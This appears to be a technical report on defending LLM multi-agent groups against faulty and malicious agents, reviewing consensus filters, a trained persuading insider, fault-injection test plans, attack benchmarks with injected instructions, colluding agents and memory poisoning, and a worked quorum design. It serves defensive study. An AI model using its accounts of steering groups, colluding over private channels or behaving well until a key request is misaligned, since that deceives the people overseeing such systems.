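| Questions and strong model | Strong agents before the exchange | Majority after CP-WBFT | Majority after Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% | 47.2% | 74.4% |
| Commonsense, GPT-5 | 83–85% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
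| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78% | 0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

Self-Anchored Consensus did far better, but the last row also shows that discussion can lower accuracy. All four strong agents solved every HMMT-25 problem before they exchanged messages, so an immediate majority vote would have been right every time. Six rounds of screened discussion lowered accuracy to 93.3%. The method also requires 91 model calls for seven agents over six rounds, while a simple vote requires seven.

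The liars in these tests passed on a weaker model's answers and claimed full confidence. They didn't adapt their arguments to the agents they were trying to mislead.

### One insider trained to persuade

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied a more capable attacker. Three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds with one insider trained to argue for wrong answers. The final vote counted only the honest agents, so the insider could affect it only by changing their answers.

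The honest agents' accuracy fell from 69% to 25%. Ju and colleagues then tried versions of the three filters. Because multiple-choice options have no highest or lowest value, their version of W-MSR had each agent ignore the dissenting neighbour whose answer had the least support. Their version of CP-WBFT calculated confidence from the model's word probabilities instead of trusting the confidence that agents reported.

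| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy with one insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 25% |
| Ignoring the least-supported dissenter (from W-MSR) | 68% | 46% |
| Screening neighbours' messages (Self-Anchored Consensus) | 68% | 37% |
| Ignoring less confident neighbours (CP-WBFT) | 68% | 32% |
| Training the honest agents to resist persuasion | 71% | 69% |

The best filter recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. Counting support probably worked better than judging content because an agent can give a high score to a persuasive message meant to mislead it. But counting support works poorly when an honest agent has already made the mistake that the insider is arguing for.

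In a second experiment, the agents had to agree on a number. Without an insider, they succeeded 46% of the time with no defence, 72% with the confidence filter and 25% with message screening. With an insider, the success rate was about 14% in all three cases, and trimming extreme numbers raised it only to 23%. A designer who tested these defences without an attacker would have chosen the confidence filter, which gave no protection against the insider.

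Training the honest agents restored almost all of the lost accuracy in the debates. Ju and colleagues collected situations in which an insider had tried to persuade an honest agent and sampled several replies to each. They then fine-tuned the model to prefer replies that kept the answer the agent had given without an attack. The training didn't use the correct answers, so it taught agents to hold their position, whether right or wrong. Accuracy without an attack didn't fall, which suggests that the agents could still learn from other honest agents. The training also worked against a persuasion method from an earlier study, raising accuracy from 43% to 68%.

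These results may overstate how well the defences work, because Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the insider against any of them. They also tested only one insider at a time, and left groups with colluding insiders, different models or tools for future work. This defence also requires a model that the designer can fine-tune. Where that isn't possible, the designer can instead weight agents by their record on questions with known answers, though this has the weaknesses that Abedini and colleagues found.

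### Choosing a method for numbers, choices and text

For numbers, the safest default is to collect the estimates secretly and take the median. The designer can also calculate how far f liars could have moved it. Removing the f highest reports and taking the median of the rest gives the lowest value the honest median could have had, and removing the f lowest gives the highest. For the reports 10, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 13 with f = 2, those limits are 10.5 and 12.5. If the decision changes at 11 hours, which is between the limits, the group's estimate can't settle it, and someone should inspect the machine. W-MSR is useful when no single place can collect all the reports.

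When agents choose among fixed options, there are no extreme values to trim, so a secret vote remains the safer default. If the winner leads by more than f votes, it would also have won with only the honest agents' votes. A smaller lead calls for more evidence or a human decision. Confidence shouldn't affect a vote's weight unless it is measured in a way the agents can't manipulate.

Free text has no median, so the designer should turn it into numbers or choices where possible. Agents reviewing a contract could each answer a fixed list of questions, and a program could count the answers to each one. If the group needs a finished document, separate evaluators can score several drafts, and a program can compare the drafts' median scores. When agents must read one another's arguments, the designer can screen the messages and use models trained to resist persuasion. A program should also check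 whatever claims it can in the chosen text, such as calculations or quotations.

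## Testing the system with planted faulty agents

A quorum or a secret vote protects a group only if the finished system behaves as its designer assumed. The designer can check this by making some agents fail on purpose and comparing the results with normal runs. Engineers call this *fault injection* and have long used it to study failures too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

### A test plan

The plan starts with harmless failures and ends with a coordinated attack.

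| Planted fault | How to plant it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Stop one agent, then two, and so on, including partway through a message | How many outages block the group |
| Independent errors | Give randomly chosen agents wrong answers, drawn separately for each | Whether the group outvotes ordinary mistakes |
| A shared error | Plant one error in every agent that uses a given model, prompt, data source or provider, then repeat for the next component | Whether a single cause can decide the outcome |
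| One malicious agent | Tell one agent to push for a particular wrong outcome, then repeat in every position | How much each position is worth to an attacker |
| Several malicious agents | Give two agents the same target and a private channel, then add more | The steering number |

A group of nine agents has nine possible positions for one faulty agent, 36 for two and 84 for three. If some agents are interchangeable, far fewer combinations need testing. The most urgent combinations to test are those that a single owner, a single provider or someone with one stolen password could control.

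Every run needs a matching run with the same request and settings but no planted fault. Language models vary from run to run, so it's best to repeat the matching run several times. The tester then records three results separately:

- **Steering:** how often the group adopted the attackers' target when it otherwise would not have.
- **Blocking:** how often it reached no decision by the deadline.
- **Normal cost:** the accuracy, time and model calls of the defended system when nothing is wrong, compared with the same system without the defence.

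Wrong decisions that nobody was pushing for belong in a separate count, because they show damage but not control.

The tester also has to confirm that each fault happened. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, scheduled 16,200 runs with lost, late or damaged messages, and in 318 of them the fault never reached its target. Counting those runs as survived would have overstated the systems' robustness. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. When part of a message was missing but the rest was readable, that figure was 76.2%. Crash tests should therefore include messages with parts missing, as well as agents that send nothing.

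*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can plant faults in agents' messages, model calls and tool calls. It keeps matching logs of normal and faulty runs, but people still have to compare them.

### Faulty agents in chains, flat groups and hierarchies

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) planted one faulty agent at a time in six existing systems of two to five agents. One method rewrote an agent's instructions so that it kept its role but made mistakes that were hard to notice. The other intercepted the agent's messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. Rewriting the instructions more closely imitates a malicious agent, while intercepting messages lets the tester control the exact number of errors.

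The four tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 trick arithmetic questions, 100 translations of ambiguous sentences, and 80 comparisons of chatbot answers that people had also judged. In the *linear* systems, each agent passed its work to the next. In the *flat* ones, agents talked back and forth as equals. In the *hierarchical* ones, a higher-level agent also oversaw the others. The table shows average scores out of 100.

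| Structure | GPT-3.5: no fault | Rewritten agent | Altered messages | GPT-4o: no fault | Rewritten agent | Altered messages | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 23.7 |
| Flat | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 5.5 |

Scores fell most in programming, by 22.6 points on average, compared with 9.9 in arithmetic and about five in each of the other tasks. Semantic errors did more damage to programs than syntax errors, which other agents noticed more easily. A false comment that a bug had been fixed could also lead agents to accept the faulty code. In a few cases the planted errors raised the score, because an obvious mistake led agents to recheck the work and find an older mistake too.

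Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same answer. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because one linear and one flat system did only the programming task, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks.

The main comparison also planted the fault in a worker, never in the agent at the top. In further tests, corrupting the agent that gave instructions did more harm than corrupting the one that followed them. One hierarchical system solved 16% of the arithmetic questions when only its solver was rewritten to be faulty, 14% when the solver and critic were both faulty, and 2% when the solver and planner were. Abedini and colleagues similarly found that an attacker is most dangerous at the hub.

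The hierarchical systems again lost the least in a repeat of the experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, but the order of the other two changed. When messages were altered, the flat systems lost 40.2 points and the linear ones lost 35.1.

Zhou and colleagues found a different ranking using DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models. Their "flat" workflows succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for sequential workflows and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. The flat workflow was a chain with a second path that carried the same evidence directly to the final agent, and the hierarchy had no such path. In both studies, the structure that did best gave the deciding agent a second source for what it needed, so a designer should look for that feature and not rely on the name of the structure.

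### Two remedies

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on a linear system and a flat one. The *Challenger* adds to every agent's instructions that it should question the work it receives. The *Inspector* is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects errors before passing it on. These are the programming scores of the linear system, which ran GPT-3.5.

| Planted fault | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
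|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten agent | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Together the remedies recovered 96.4% of the performance lost to a rewritten agent, with almost no effect on normal accuracy. The faulty agent did not try to evade the remedies or push for a particular outcome, so the scores measure resistance to sabotage, not to steering. Controlling an Inspector that can rewrite every message would give an attacker the most influence, so the test plan needs a separate row for a compromised Inspector.

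### What later benchmarks have added

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of attacks. Its benchmark has 300 attack cases and 100 harmless tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. The attack cases are split evenly among six types: malicious instructions in the user's request, malicious instructions in a tool's output, a false claim of authority, one Byzantine agent, two colluding agents, and two agents that contradict each other. The ten models tested include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-32B, all well behind the current best.

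In Magentic-One, an arrangement with a central coordinator, malicious instructions in the request succeeded in about 81% of cases, a Byzantine agent in 44% and a colluding pair in 4%. The rate for colluding pairs is low partly because both agents had to carry out their part, while at least one did so in 22% of cases. The Byzantine attack counted as a success if the output was misleading or the task failed, so the 44% figure doesn't separate steering the system from blocking it.

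Kavathekar and colleagues also combine safety and usefulness into one score. In the two arrangements built with CrewAI, a software framework for groups of agents, the small Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, largely because it refused more often. From that score alone, a designer couldn't tell a group that resists attacks from one that refuses too much work.

A group's structure also matters when the user is the attacker, but no structure is always safest. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful tasks to groups of agents running GPT-4o. When the tasks used a web browser, groups with a central coordinator completed 31% of them, the highest rate of the three structures. On programming tasks, the same structure had the lowest rate, 17.5%, while a chain completed 42.5%. Groups running GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the browser tasks and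 none of the programming tasks. Results from one model or type of task therefore don't reliably predict results from another.

*A2ASecBench*, by Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), adds six attacks on the protocols that agents from different suppliers use to find one another and hand over work. For *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over many sessions.

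### How much a clean test shows

The 3/N rule comes from a short calculation. Suppose an attack would steer the group at a true rate r. The chance that N independent trials all come out clean is (1 − r)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

If the planted agents never steer the system in 300 trials, the 95% upper limit on the steering rate is 0.99%. If they steer it once, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Berdoz and colleagues ran 25 games per setting, and with no steering in 25 trials, the rate could still be as high as 11%.

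The trials must be independent. If the request largely determines the result, 300 runs consisting of ten on each of 30 requests give little more information than 30 trials, for which the limit is 9.5%. Spreading 300 trials over nine positions leaves about 33 for each, so a 1% limit for every position requires 2,700 trials. Even 1% may not be low enough if an attacker can try many times.

The limit applies only to the attack tested, on similar requests and the same version of the system. Kavathekar and colleagues also tried an agent that relied on persuasion alone, and it failed with every model and arrangement. But Ju and colleagues trained an insider to persuade, and it changed many honest agents' answers. Resisting the first agent would therefore have been very weak evidence that a system could resist the second.

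A separate test should cover attackers who adapt to the defence. The testers get a full description of the defence and a copy of the system to practise on. They can revise the malicious agent's instructions, train the agent, or have it behave well until an important request arrives. They then stop changing the attack and run it on requests they haven't seen. If the attack fails, that shows only that these testers couldn't devise a successful one with the time and money they had, so the test report should state how much of each.

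### Watching the system in operation

The log should record every message with its sender, recipients, time and model version, along with each agent's verdict before and after reading it. An operator can then see whose messages came before a changed verdict. Because influence varies with the question, the operator should look separately at high-stakes decisions and at cases where discussion overturned the first verdicts. Testing whether a message caused a change requires a rerun without that message.

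After each model update, the operator should rerun the independence test before the new version votes on anything important. Updating one provider's agents at a time limits the damage if an update introduces a shared error.

When an agent looks suspicious, removing its vote isn't enough if the others have already read its messages. Its arguments stay in their conversation histories, and Vaid found that agents copied cheats from a shared record even after a reviewer had rejected them. Long-term memory makes this worse. According to Chu, one malicious document can corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. A safe response has these steps:

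1. Cut off the suspect's messages, vote and tools, and keep its logs.
2. Find the first message that could be bad and every agent that read it, directly or in another agent's summary.
3. Restart those agents from a state saved before that message, and remove anything they have since written to shared memory.
4. Repeat any decisions they took part in, without the suspect.

The quorum should stay the same during this process, because lowering it would make the remaining attackers more powerful. An attacker could also try to get honest agents isolated by making them look suspicious, so a person should approve any isolation that would leave the group barely able to decide.

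### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose nine agents review requests to widen software permissions. They discuss each request for ten rounds and then vote, and five approvals pass it. Every figure below is illustrative, and the assessment assumes the following:

- Three providers each run three agents on their own model.
- A model's three copies always make the same mistakes, while different models err independently.
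- Each model wrongly approves 2% of harmful requests and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones.
- Every honest agent starts 90% confident in its verdict, has a susceptibility of 0.8 and no inertia, and divides its attention equally among the other eight.
- Malicious agents never change their position.
- Attackers can't alter the program that counts the votes, and a request without enough approvals goes to a person.

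The first step is to apply the Friedkin–Johnsen model. With this confidence and susceptibility, honest agents who start with the right answer switch to the wrong one once attackers get more than 20% of their attention. One attacker gets 12.5% and two get 25%, so the steering number is two. With two attackers, the honest agents switch in the fifth round.

An attacker who knows which requests fool one of the models needs to control even fewer agents. Without an attacker, the other six agents persuade the three mistaken ones to change their answer. With one malicious agent at another provider, the same equations give a final belief in the wrong answer of 0.69 for the mistaken agents and 0.55 for the remaining honest agents. All nine then approve, so the steering number on such requests is one.

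The first change is to have the agents vote secretly, without discussion. It then takes five attackers to get a bad request approved if every honest agent is right. If a request fools one model, the three agents running it will approve it, so two attackers at the other providers are enough.

**Second change: a quorum of seven.** The steering number rises to seven, or to four on a request that fools one model.

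| Design | Steering number: all honest agents right | Steering number: one model wrong | Malicious providers needed in these two cases | Agents that can stop a good request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion, then five of nine | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Secret vote, five of nine | 5 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 5 |
| Secret vote, seven of nine | 7 | 4 | 3 and 2 | 3 |

The order of the changes matters because raising the quorum while keeping the discussion would leave the steering number at two, since all the honest agents switch together. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) gives a simpler example. If five independent agents each wrongly approve with probability 0.3, a rule that requires unanimity fails 0.24% of the time. If the agents average their views before voting, they all follow the initial majority, and the failure rate rises to 16.3%.

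With a secret vote and no attackers, raising the quorum from five to seven increases the share of good requests sent to a person from 0.7% to 14%, because one mistaken model is then enough to hold up a request. An outage at any provider would then also stop every approval. However, a malicious provider that pushes harmful requests without knowing which ones fool the other models succeeds 0.04% of the time instead of 4%.

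Adding a fourth provider, with three agents running its own equally accurate and independent model, would ease this trade-off. A quorum of seven out of 12 survives one provider's outage and sends only 1.4% of good requests to a person. A malicious provider would succeed about 0.12% of the time.

Susceptibility is the least certain input. The original design's steering number on ordinary requests would be three if susceptibility were 0.7, but one if it were 0.9. The designer should therefore plant one, two and then three attackers in the original system to find how many are needed to steer it. For the final design, the most important test is to make all three of one provider's agents malicious, first on 300 ordinary harmful requests and then on requests known to fool one of the other models.

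The designer should also plant a false reading in any monitoring feed that all nine agents use. If the reading makes a harmful request look safe, all nine may approve it under any of these designs. The steering number is then zero, and the designer needs to add a second source of evidence rather than change the vote again.
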